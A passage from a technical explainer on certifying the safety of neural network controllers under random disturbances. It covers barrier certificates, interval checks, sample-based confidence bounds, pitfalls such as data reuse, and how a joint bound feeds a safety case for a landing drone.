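The method of proof therefore accounted for much of the gap between certainty and the 90% to 97% that Žikelić and colleagues certified on three of these tasks.

On three-dimensional tasks, the combined method certified a probability of 0.999999 for a triple integrator in about eight minutes and 0.9999 for a planar robot in about seven. On a four-dimensional task, it certified 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

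### A worked case with both stages

Neustroev and colleagues apply the loop to their continuous-time reach-avoid-stay certificates, with a fixed policy. The expected rate of change LV has an explicit formula in the first and second derivatives of V, so they don't need to estimate an average over disturbances. They use smooth activation functions so that these derivatives exist, and pass intervals through one network that computes V and another that computes LV.

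Interval bounds are loose, so a network trained to meet the required levels exactly would probably fail the check. The algorithm therefore trains for a failure probability κ times smaller than the permitted one. With a permitted failure probability of 0.1 and κ = 4, training aims for 0.025 in each stage. In the reach stage, V should then be at least 40 in the unsafe set, although 10 would be enough.

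Each training step uses 256 random points. After every thousand steps, the program computes bounds on V for all cells and reads the certified levels off the worst ones:

- For the reach level, it takes the highest upper bound among cells that touch the initial set and the lowest lower bound among cells that touch the unsafe set. If these are 1.5 and 20, the level is 1 − 1.5/20 = 0.925.
- For the stay level, it takes the lowest upper bound among cells that touch the target and the lowest lower bound among cells on the target's boundary. If these are 0.05 and 0.8, the level is 1 − 0.05/0.8 = 0.9375.

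If either level is below the required 0.9, training continues. Otherwise the program checks that LV is negative. Many cells fail at first, because the bounds on LV are much looser than those on V. The program splits each failing cell into four and tries again, up to a fixed depth.

| | Pendulum | Geometric Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 2 |
| Required reach and stay levels | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
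| Starting grid | 400 × 400 | 200 × 200 |
| Maximum number of splits | 5 | 2 |
| Mean time per verification | 14.9 s | 21.1 s |
| Mean number of verifications | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The means are over five random seeds. Multiplying them gives a total verification time on a laptop of about 50 seconds for the pendulum and four minutes for the other system.

The published description contains one error in the training and two in the check. The training error is a loss term that penalises low values of V inside the target, where V should be low. This could waste time but cannot produce a false certificate, because the check does not use the loss. The two errors in the check can make a guarantee false.

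The check of LV covers only cells where V lies entirely between the levels α_S and β_RA. It skips cells where V crosses either level, although the theorem needs the inequality in part of each. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this at the upper level by including every cell whose lower bound on V is below it. Nothing rules out very low values of V outside the target, either. The program would skip cells with such values, so it could certify a system that settles there and never reaches the target. To close both gaps, the program should check LV in every cell that contains a state with V between the two levels, and confirm that V is at least β_S everywhere outside the target.

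### Checking the stay stage

A valid bound on staying forever also needs LV ≤ 0 in the innermost part of the target, which the theorem of Neustroev and colleagues leaves out. Adding this inequality to the program is difficult because LV cannot be negative at the lowest point of V, where the slope is zero and V does not curve downwards in any direction. Even if LV is exactly zero there, the interval bound for a cell around that point will almost always be slightly positive, however small the cell, so the engineer has to deal with the last few cells by a separate argument.

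A finite stay is easier to check because LV may be positive. The program takes the highest upper bound on LV in the target as the rate c in the bound (V(x₀) + cT)/β. However, any overestimate of c is multiplied by the length of the stay. If the program overestimates the drone's rate by β/100,000 per step, the bound on the probability of leaving rises by 0.06 over 6,000 steps, which is three times the drone's whole stay allowance of 0.02.

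### Putting the bounds into the training

In the usual loop, a network can do well on its training points but fail the check between them. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval bounds into the loss. Its method, Hard-SAT, calculates the largest violation the bounds allow in each cell and trains the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, every inequality holds in every cell, so the certificate needs no separate check. During training, Hard-SAT regularly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin.

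The comparison of Hard-SAT with the code of Neustroev and colleagues used reach-avoid tasks with fixed policies and a required probability of 0.95. To make the comparison fair, all stay-related training and checks were removed from the earlier code, so neither set of results supports a stay bound.

| System | Earlier code: time | Earlier code: cells | Hard-SAT: time | Hard-SAT: cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
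| Pendulum, 2D | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 2D | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| The same, 3D | out of memory | 434,186 | 640 s | 7,319 |
| The same, 4D | not run | – | 4,241 s | 61,228 |
| The same, 5D | not run | – | 114,282 s | 342,208 |

Hard-SAT needed far fewer cells, but it took three times as long on the pendulum, and the five-dimensional run lasted almost 32 hours. The higher-dimensional systems are easier than their dimension suggests, because the distance from zero, ‖x‖, tends to shrink in all of them. If entering the unsafe box is the only way to fail, a few lines of algebra with V = ‖x‖¹⁴ are enough to prove a probability of 0.967 for the five-dimensional system. The run times are therefore a better guide to how much computation the method needs than to how hard the problem is.

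Hard-SAT can also train the policy and the certificate together, because both affect the bound on LV. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems, again with a required reach-avoid probability of 0.95.

| System | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2D | 291 s | 3,944 |
| Geometric Brownian motion with a target away from zero, 2D | 342 s | 1,681 |
| Lorenz system (chaotic), 3D | 14,176 s | 68,502 |
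| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, 3D | 82,071 s | 167,411 |

Every simulated run reached its target safely. But the loss includes no requirement on LV inside the target, so training does not push the policy to stay there. The aircraft's task, for example, is only to get from near-hover to a range of forward speeds and angles. An engineer could add a finite-stay condition, because the method works with other inequalities of the same kind.

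For a ten-dimensional system, Kong and colleagues replaced the cells with up to a million sampled states. This took about a minute and a half, but the inequalities may still fail in a small, unknown part of the state space. The reach-avoid bound follows only if they hold there too.

### What can still make a checked bound false

A verification method is sound if every bound it certifies is true of the model. A sound check of all the cells leaves no confidence shortfall because it covers every state and uses the known noise distribution. If the wind model were exact, the drone's δ_R and δ_S would both be zero.

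Rounding errors can invalidate the check. Interval bounds are valid on a computer only if the software rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or leaves enough room for the error. In single precision, neighbouring numbers close to a million are about 0.06 apart, so an ordinary certificate for a probability of 0.999999 cannot represent a decrease of 0.01 near its unsafe level of about a million. Logarithmic certificates have much less trouble with rounding because their values are smaller. The ones that Badings and colleagues trained for that probability take values only between −20 and 75.

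The cells may also not cover every state the system can reach. In the pendulum task of Neustroev and colleagues, the cells cover speeds up to 20 radians per second, but the unsafe set occupies only two corners of that region. Noise can push the pendulum out through other parts of the region's edge, where V may be low, and the check does not apply outside the region. Kong and colleagues avoid this by including the edge in the unsafe set.

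Finer cells and exact arithmetic do not help if the theorem itself lacks an inequality, as with the pendulum's stay bound.

### How far the tools reach

A uniform grid with 200 cells per dimension has 40,000 cells in two dimensions, 8 million in three and 64 trillion in six. Splitting cells only where necessary greatly reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with dimension. Hard-SAT's running time on geometric Brownian motion rose about twentyfold with each added dimension between two and five. At that rate, a six-dimensional system would take almost four weeks. A drone has six state variables for position and velocity alone, and its tilt adds more.

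Tools that ignore random noise can handle more dimensions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 tasks with neural network controllers. Each tool follows a set of starting states forward in time and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach. The results are worst-case proofs or counterexamples, without probabilities.

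The largest system with a successful proof was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to settle into a narrow band of altitudes and stay there, within a five-second horizon. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts, while JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction. The quadrotor problem is much closer to the drone's task than the two-dimensional examples are, but it has no wind and lasts only five seconds.

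Even a problem with few state variables can be hard to verify. A spacecraft docking task with four remains unsolved, partly because its speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's computed region grew until it was too large to prove anything, even though the simulated runs looked stable. The way a policy is trained can also affect verification time. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a policy from standard reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the state.

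The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025. The longest task that any tool verified for its full starting set lasts 20 seconds, while the drone has to hover for 600 seconds.

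## Guarantees from samples and what confidence costs

An ordinary certificate requires the distribution of the disturbances, but the drone's operator has only recordings of gusts. The most direct way to use these recordings is to run the policy many times and count the failures.

### Counting failures in test runs

Suppose a fixed policy fails with unknown probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is above the allowance ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. A verifier who accepts a policy only after N successes in N runs therefore accepts one that breaks the allowance with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

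N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For small ε the denominator is close to ε, so N is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.002, the rule requires 122 runs.

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra runs because the number of runs, N, depends on δ only through its logarithm. With ε at 0.05, reducing δ from 0.002 to one in a million raises N from 122 to 270. Lowering the failure allowance ε requires many more runs because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. With δ at 0.002, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises N from 122 to 1,240, and an ε of one in a million would require more than six million runs.

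The rule is hard on good policies. One that fails on 1% of runs is well within an allowance of 5%, but it gets through 122 runs without a failure only 29% of the time. The verifier can tolerate some failures by using the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k failures in N runs, this bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ

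C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. The table shows how many runs are needed to establish ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.002 for different numbers of failures.

| Failures tolerated | Runs needed | Chance that a policy with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 166 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 204 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 305 | 0.91 |

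The verifier has to choose the row before testing. A verifier who plans 122 runs, sees one failure and continues to 166 has given the policy two chances to pass, which raises the probability of accepting a bad policy above 0.002.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

It also covers averages of quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of the hover a drone spends inside its box. For plain counts of failures, it requires more runs than necessary. Even with no failures, establishing ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.002 takes 1,243 runs, ten times as many as the exact rule, because N grows with 1/ε².

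### Testing the drone by stage or all at once

The drone's operator can test the approach and the hover separately and add the allowances, or test whole missions against the combined allowance. Both plans guarantee a success probability of at least 0.95 with confidence 0.998.

| Test | ε | δ | Runs without failure | Length of a run | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach only | 0.03 | 0.001 | 227 | 60 s | 13,620 s (3.8 h) |
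| Hover only | 0.02 | 0.001 | 342 | 600 s | 205,200 s (57 h) |
| Whole mission | 0.05 | 0.002 | 122 | 660 s | 80,520 s (22.4 h) |

The separate tests take 60.8 hours in total, 2.7 times as long as the whole-mission test, because each stage gets only part of the allowance, and a smaller allowance requires more runs.

The operator's split is also poor because it gives the smaller allowance to the stage with the longer runs. If each run of a stage takes time c, testing that stage takes about c·ln(1/δ)/ε. Giving a stage slightly more allowance shortens its testing by an amount proportional to c/ε², so the total time is lowest when c/ε² is the same for both stages. Each allowance should therefore be proportional to the square root of the stage's run time. For runs of 60 and 600 seconds, this gives ε_R = 0.012 and ε_S = 0.038. The approach then needs 573 runs and the hover 179, for a total of 39.4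 hours. This is a third less than before, but still well above the 22.4 hours needed to test whole missions.

Another drawback of separate testing is that the hover runs have to start in the states in which the drone actually arrives, in their true proportions. The easiest way to produce these states is to fly the approach first, which makes each hover test a test of the whole mission.

So testing the whole mission is the better choice if the operator can simulate it, and separate bounds are useful when one stage is too long to simulate. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) sets out what finite runs can show about an endless task. For finite runs to give a lower bound, the score on the part of the run already seen must never exceed the score of the complete run. Reaching a target meets this condition, because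 a drone that has arrived by second 50 still counts as having arrived if it later leaves. Staying forever doesn't, because a drone that has hovered for a week may leave the next day. Test runs can therefore give a lower bound on the chance of arriving eventually, but none above zero on the chance of staying forever.

Separate bounds also let the verifier use a different method for each stage. If the verifier proves that the arrival set is a robust invariant set, ε_S and δ_S are zero and the approach can use the whole allowance and shortfall. The approach then needs 122 runs of 60 seconds, or about two hours of simulation. If the operator later replaces the approach controller, the hover proof remains valid and only the approach tests need repeating. A hover bound from test runs would be harder to reuse, because a new approach controller may deliver the drone in different states.

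### Sampled disturbances in place of all disturbances

Unlike test runs, a certificate covers a whole region of starting states. An engineer can use the scenario approach to build one without knowing the noise distribution. The engineer imposes the certificate's conditions only for a sample of disturbances, and the theory bounds how often a new disturbance will violate them.

The simplest case has a single unknown. Suppose the engineer wants a wind speed that gusts rarely exceed and takes the strongest of N recorded gusts. More than a share ε of future gusts will exceed this speed only if all N recorded gusts fell outside the strongest share ε. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, as in the zero-failure rule. With 227 independent gusts, at most 3% of future gusts will exceed the recorded maximum, with confidence 0.999.

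A certificate has more unknowns, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. If there are m of them and the problem is convex, at most m of the sampled disturbances determine the best solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The probability that the solution violates the condition for more than a share ε of new disturbances is then at most

Σ (from i = 0 to m − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

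This is the probability of fewer than m failures in N runs at failure rate ε. Fitting m numbers to the data therefore costs as many samples as a test that tolerates m − 1 failures. By the table above, a design with six unknowns needs 305 samples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.002. A simpler formula that is always sufficient is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

It asks for 489 samples in the same case.

Test data normally has to be separate from design data, but here the engineer uses the same samples to design the certificate and to support the guarantee. The bound accounts for this reuse through m, and a correction this small is enough only if the design problem is convex. The problem is convex for a polynomial with unknown coefficients, because the certificate conditions are linear in those coefficients, but not for a neural network with unknown weights.

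For other kinds of function, the finite-time paper by Wu and colleagues uses the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. If this dimension is d, the sample size is

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + d·ln(40/ε))

The resulting confidence applies to one starting state at a time. The scenario version in the same paper covers all the states together, so it is the better choice for a verifier who plans to multiply a stay bound by a reach bound.

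### A sampled approach followed by a certain stay

The infinite-time paper by Wu and colleagues combines the scenario approach with a robust invariant set, with the aim of keeping the system in a safe region forever. The dynamics and the bounded range of the disturbances are known, but the distribution of the disturbances is not. The method first computes a robust invariant set S inside the safe region, without using samples. It then bounds the probability of reaching S from outside S without leaving the safe region.

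For this second step it looks for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region. From every safe state outside S, h must grow by at least a factor γ > 1 at each step:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ γh(x(t))

If this held for every disturbance, no system that started with h ≥ β > 0 could leave the safe region, because h would remain positive. The system also couldn't stay outside S for long. If H is the largest value of h in the safe region outside S, repeated growth would take h above H, so the system must enter S within

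K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With γ = 1.2, β = 1 and H = 30, for instance, K is 19.

The program imposes the growth condition only for M sampled disturbances. If M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), then with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance has probability at least 1 − ε of satisfying the condition from all relevant states at once. The disturbances are independent, so K of them in a row satisfy it with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. After K such disturbances the system is in S and cannot leave, so the joint probability of reaching S safely and staying there is also at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. This joint bound still holds with confidence 1 − δ, because the invariant set does not depend on the data.

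Suppose the system has to reach S within K = 20 steps, h has m = 15 coefficients, δ is one in a million and the target probability is 0.99. The allowance per step must satisfy (1 − ε)²⁰ ≥ 0.99, so ε is about 0.000502. The formula then gives

M ≥ (2/0.000502)(13.8 + 15) ≈ 115,000

Here too, the required number of samples grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. Raising δ to 0.001 would still require 87,000 samples. At the original δ, using the exact sum instead of the simple formula requires about 82,000. The VC-dimension formula, with d = 15, requires about 1.8 million.

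The implementation has one more unknown, a factor that scales part of the algebraic proof, so its formula uses m + 1 instead of m. This raises the required number of samples to about 119,000. The implementation fixes other parts of the proof using a separate set of disturbances, because fitting them to the main sample would add many more unknowns.

For the drone, K is 600 and the reach allowance is 0.03, which leaves about 0.00005 per step. With δ_R = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, the formula requires about 863,000 disturbance samples, or 24 hours of wind at ten samples a second. But 15 coefficients are only enough for a degree-four polynomial in two variables. A degree-four polynomial in six variables has 210, which raises the requirement to 8.5 million samples, or about ten days of wind. The samples would have to be random changes in wind speed, since successive gusts are not independent.

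Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems with δ = 0.001. In the first, each of two state variables halves at every step, apart from noise that gets stronger farther from the centre. The disturbance ranges from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.07. A worst-case proof has to allow for values near 1, which practically never occur, and it cannot certify any state outside the invariant set S. With ε = 0.03, the sampled proof certifies a probability of at least 0.94 of staying safe forever from the state (0.45, 0), which is outside S. This bound is 0.97², with one factor of 0.97 for each of the two steps allowed to reach S. The team's finite-time method multiplies by 0.97 for every step of the horizon, so its bound for the same state is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

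The table gives the share of the safe region that each method certified in three of the nine systems, averaged over three random seeds.

| System | Invariant set alone | With a worst-case approach | Sampled, probability ≥ 0.8 | Sampled, probability ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, 2 variables | 10% | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Predator-prey model, 2 variables | 67% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Largest system, 6 variables | 7% | 7% | 19% | 73% |

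In all nine systems, the region certified with probability 0.8 or more was larger than the region certified by either worst-case method. The invariant set does not have to be the largest possible. In the predator-prey system, the sampled method started from an invariant set covering 12% of the region and certified 89% of the region at some positive probability.

The certified figures are low for a safety-critical system. A per-step allowance of 0.03 limits the bound to 0.97 from any state outside S, and to 0.63 after 15 steps. In simulations of the predator-prey model, the growth condition held at more than 99.6% of steps from every state tried, so a low bound doesn't necessarily mean that a system is dangerous. Raising the bound mainly requires more data. The first example, with 15 coefficients, needed 1,528 samples, and a bound of 0.99 over 20 steps at the same δ would need about 60 times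 as many. Each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation, which already took about four minutes.

The stay part of the guarantee depends on the disturbance range, which no number of samples can confirm, because a gust stronger than any on record may be possible but rare.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

Salamati and colleagues go further and assume that the verifier knows neither the noise distribution nor the dynamics, and can only put the system in a chosen state and observe its next state. The certificate B gives the same kind of bound as for a finite stay. If B is at most 1 on the initial set, is at least λ on the unsafe set and rises by no more than c per step on average, the system avoids the unsafe set for T steps with probability at least 1 − (1 + cT)/λ.

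Two approximations replace the missing model. At each sampled state, the program estimates the expected next value of B by averaging over repeated observations, and adds a margin for the error in that average. It then checks the conditions at a finite number of states and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them. The confidence in the result is at least

1 − 3β − β_s

This is a union bound over the averages, which may mislead with probability β_s, and the sampled states, which may mislead with probability β in each of three regions. A shorter version of the same work, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), had stated the confidence as 1 − β − β_s.

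In one example, three connected rooms start at 17 to 18 °C and must not heat up to 29 °C within three steps of five minutes. With β = 0.005/3 and β_s = 0.005, the confidence is 99%. The method used six million states with 400 observations at each, 2.4 billion in all, and certified a probability of 0.80 that the rooms stay below 29 °C. The true probability is practically 1, because the rooms have no heating, the outdoor temperature is 10 °C and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, so the rooms cool down. A room that starts at 17 °C falls below 17 °C in the first five minutes and leaves the range of temperatures in which the method checked the certificate.

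Most of the sampled states are needed to cover the gaps between samples. Halving the distance between neighbouring samples takes eight times as many samples in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

The proof also does not establish the stated 99% confidence without a further argument. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the error of an average at a single state, for a certificate chosen in advance. With 400 observations, the inequality allows the error to exceed the margin with probability up to 0.005, so across six million states, as many as 30,000 averages could be expected to have errors larger than the margin. The optimisation also picks the certificate after seeing the data, and will tend to pick one for which the errors are favourable. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that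 a bound for a fixed function does not automatically extend to one selected from the data.

Their own method drops the Lipschitz constant and accepts a weaker guarantee with three levels. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the data, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe region have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of remaining in it at the next step. The simplest version observes one transition from each of N random states and needs

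N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

The product α₁α₂ comes from Markov's inequality. If the average violation probability over all states is at most α₁α₂, then at most a fraction α₁ of the states can have a violation probability above α₂. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and four coefficients, N is 15,053.

Observing more transitions from each state allows a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 states and one transition from each, Wu and colleagues certify a one-step probability of 0.80 for 80% of the states. Ten transitions from each state raise the certified probability to 0.96 for the same share.

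Their general formula for this version is looser than necessary, as they acknowledge, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. In the main experiments, they use 3,764 states with 45 transitions each to certify a probability of 0.95 for 95% of the states. By the scenario bound, a random state and 45 random disturbances include a violation with probability at most 0.01. By Markov's inequality, for 95% of the states, the probability of a violation among 45 disturbances is at most 0.2. That probability would exceed 0.2 if the violation probability for one disturbance were above 0.005, so the same data support a one-step probability of 0.995 for these states.

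Wu and colleagues propose reapplying the guarantee at each step as the system runs. This suits online monitoring but does not give a bound for a whole mission. The 5% of states without a guarantee is measured by volume, not by how often the drone visits them, so the drone may fly through those states. For the same reason, the guarantee cannot serve as the stay factor in the product rule, which needs a bound from every arrival state.

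Schnitzer and colleagues put the levels in a more useful place for an operator with many sites. A single policy faces tasks drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and each task may have its own dynamics. For a required performance B, the guarantee has the form

P_data [ P_task (performance on the task ≥ B) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

For the drone, a task would be a landing site with its own wind, and B could be a mission success probability of 0.95. The verifier has data from only some of the sites, and from a finite number of runs at each, and both limits weaken the guarantee. Earlier work assumed that performance on each sampled task was known exactly.

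Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to survive five steps along a corridor. At each step it slips with probability p, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, and each task has a different p. The distribution of p is known here, so the true share of tasks that meet any requirement B can be calculated. They computed certified shares from 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence, and found them sound and close to the true shares.

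A union bound shows roughly what that much data can support, with half of the 1% shortfall in confidence assigned to the sites and the other half divided among the 250 sets of runs. If none of the 250,000 runs fails, each sampled site has a success probability of at least 0.989, and at least 97.9% of all sites reach that level. One successful run at each of 122 random sites would show, with 99.8% confidence, that a mission at a random site succeeds with probability at least 0.95. But that probability is an average over sites, so one site in twenty could still fail every time.

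### What breaks the guarantee

All the sample sizes above assume that the policy was not trained on the test data or, in the scenario approach, that the formula accounts for fitting the policy to the data. If an engineer trains the drone's policy on 122 wind recordings and then tests it on the same 122, a perfect score may only show that the network has learned those recordings. The verifier has to finalize the policy before testing it on new recordings.

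Sample reuse can also go unnoticed in a proof. Wu and colleagues found it in a 2020 theorem by Xue and others, which applies the scenario approach twice, once to states and once to times. Both applications use the same sampled times, which invalidates the guarantee. The replacement proof treats the disturbances in the inner statement as new draws, independent of the data used for the outer one.

Picking the best of many policies has a similar effect. A policy that fails on just over 5% of missions has a probability of about 0.0019 of passing 122 runs without a failure. If an engineer tests 1,000 such policies, at least one passes with probability 0.85, and the engineer will submit that one. One remedy is to give each policy a thousandth of the allowed shortfall in confidence. This raises the number of runs from 122 to only 256, but every candidate needs that many. Choosing a policy on one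 set of runs and then testing only that policy on 122 new ones usually takes fewer runs in total.

The same correction applies to tuning a certificate. Salamati and colleagues let the engineer choose the best of n values for a decay rate in the certificate. Their proof requires the n error probabilities to add up to at most β, so each can be at most β/n. The formula in their theorem has nβ instead of β/n, which would weaken the guarantee as n grows, so a verifier should use the condition on the sum.

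*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains a group of policies and uses test runs to estimate how much any one agent could gain by changing its behaviour. If the gain is too large, the algorithm trains the policies again. It then fixes the policies and generates fresh runs, from which it computes confidence intervals that hold jointly for all the agents' objectives. It does not use the earlier runs for these intervals because they influenced the training.

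Dependent samples make a data set look larger than it is. Suppose a tester flies 122 missions over four days, and the drone always fails on certain windy days and never on others. The tester then has four independent observations, one for each day. If no mission fails, the results are consistent, at δ = 0.002, with the drone failing on as many as 79% of days. The sample size in the formulas should be the number of independent days, and collecting 122 of them would take four months.

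Finally, a test that draws starting states at random bounds only the average failure probability over those states. A policy can meet an allowance of 0.05 on average even if it crashes every time the operator hands over control in one-twentieth of the initial set, provided it never crashes from the rest. The drone's requirement covers every state in the initial set, so the 22 hours of whole-mission tests cannot establish it on their own. The verifier needs either a certificate that holds from all the initial states at once or proof that the tested states include the worst ones.

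## Using a joint bound to approve a safety-critical controller

Suppose a reviewer deciding whether the drone may fly receives a joint bound of 0.95 with confidence 0.998. These numbers don't show which drone, wind and starting states the bound covers, or whether up to one failed mission in twenty is acceptable. Engineers set out the answers in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new UN rules on automated driving, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

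### The bound inside a safety case

The drone's safety case starts with the claim that a particular version of the policy, flown at a particular site, completes its mission often enough. The joint bound is evidence for this claim only if the wind resembles the recordings, the sensors report the state accurately and the motors respond as modelled. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of simulated flights with real ones.

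The acceptance threshold is the highest failure probability the reviewer will tolerate. It should depend on the consequences of failure, and the reviewer should set it before seeing the verified bound.

A single figure of 0.95 is hard to compare with any threshold because a crash, a late arrival and half a second outside the box all count as the same failure. If the operator splits the reach allowance into 0.025 for crashes and 0.005 for late arrivals, as before, the verifier can bound crashes during the approach separately. The hover allowance of 0.02 covers both harmless excursions and ones that end against a wall, so the reviewer has to treat all of it as possible crashes. The evidence then supports a crash probability of at most 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.045 per mission. A separate proof that the drone stays clear of the buildings while hovering could lower this bound without any change to the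 policy.

The safety case also has to cover failures that the model leaves out. If battery, motor and sensor faults together cause at most one mission in a thousand to fail, the union bound raises the bound on total failure probability from 0.05 to 0.051.

### The full certificate statement

The reviewer should ask for the guarantee in this form:

P_data [ for every x(0) in the initial set, P_w (R and S) ≥ 0.95 ] ≥ 0.998

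The phrase "for every" has to come inside the outer brackets so that the confidence covers all the starting states together. The reviewer also needs a definition of every term. The distances, speeds and dates below are examples.

| Item | Entry for the drone | What the entry prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Landing policy 4.2, identified by a checksum of its weights and code | Use of the bound for a retrained policy |
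| Initial set | 20 to 60 m from the pad, speed up to 5 m/s, tilt up to 10° | Handover from a state outside the proof |
| Unsafe set | The ground and the surveyed buildings, each enlarged by 1 m | Collisions between time steps |
| Target set | A box 4 m wide and 3 m high above the pad, speed up to 1 m/s | Disputes over what counts as an excursion |
| Arrival set | Within 0.5 m of the centre of the box, speed up to 0.3 m/s | A gap between the two proofs |
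| Horizons | 600 steps to arrive, then 6,000 steps from arrival, at ten steps a second | Late arrivals counted as successes |
| Noise model | Independent random changes in wind speed, from one unknown distribution, with the wind speed in the state | Confusion between gusts and changes in gusts |
| Data | Recordings made at the pad from March to August, in mean winds up to 8 m/s | Flights in untested weather |
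| Failure allowances | ε_R = 0.03, ε_S = 0.02, added | Confusion of success with failure levels |
| Confidence shortfalls | δ_R = δ_S = 0.001, added | A confidence level that covers only one stage |
| Method | The theorems, the verification program and its version | Reliance on a proof with a missing condition |
| Exclusions | Sensor, motor and battery faults; other aircraft; payloads above 1 kg | Double counting or omission of other hazards |

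The first entry matters most after approval, when the engineer starts sending out updates. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in the EU, defines a software identification number for the software relevant to approval. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme, that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. For the drone, the reviewer could recompute the checksum on the aircraft itself.

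### Missions, flight hours and fleets

A small failure probability per mission can produce a high chance of at least one failure over many missions. If the true failure probability is 0.05 per mission and missions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 missions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Keeping that chance near 1% requires a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per mission.

A drone mission lasts at most 660 seconds, or 0.183 hours. The operator can divide each allowance by this maximum duration to get a rate per flight hour, then use the zero-failure rule to find how many flight hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate.

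| Failure probability per mission | Failures per flight hour | Chance of a failure in 100 missions | Failure-free flying for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 99.4% | 11 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 63% | 55 hours |
| 0.001 | 0.0055 | 9.5% | 23 days |
| 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 1.0% | 229 days |
| 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000002% | 342,000 years |

If each mission has a 0.05 probability of failure, the expected number of failures in 100 missions is five whether or not the missions are independent, but the chance of at least one failure depends on independence. If all 100 missions take place on one day and their success depends entirely on the weather, that chance may be only 5%, but all 100 then fail together. An operator who cannot justify independence can still use the union bound, which gives at most a 1% chance of any failure in 100 missions if each has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

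The last row is the usual benchmark for large passenger aircraft. Regulators accept a catastrophic failure condition only if its average probability is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability from the measured failure rates of components and the redundancy in the design. For software, they control the development process instead of estimating a failure rate.

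The drone's allowance of 0.27 failures per hour is about 270 million times higher, although most of its failures would be much less serious. The best certificates for two-dimensional systems bound the probability of failure at 10⁻⁶ per run. A certificate can therefore establish lower failure probabilities than test flights can, but only for the modelled system.

### Evidence from driving

Road vehicles provide the largest body of evidence from actual operation. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to miles driven. It estimated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the US. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

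Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is about RAND's distance, which assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

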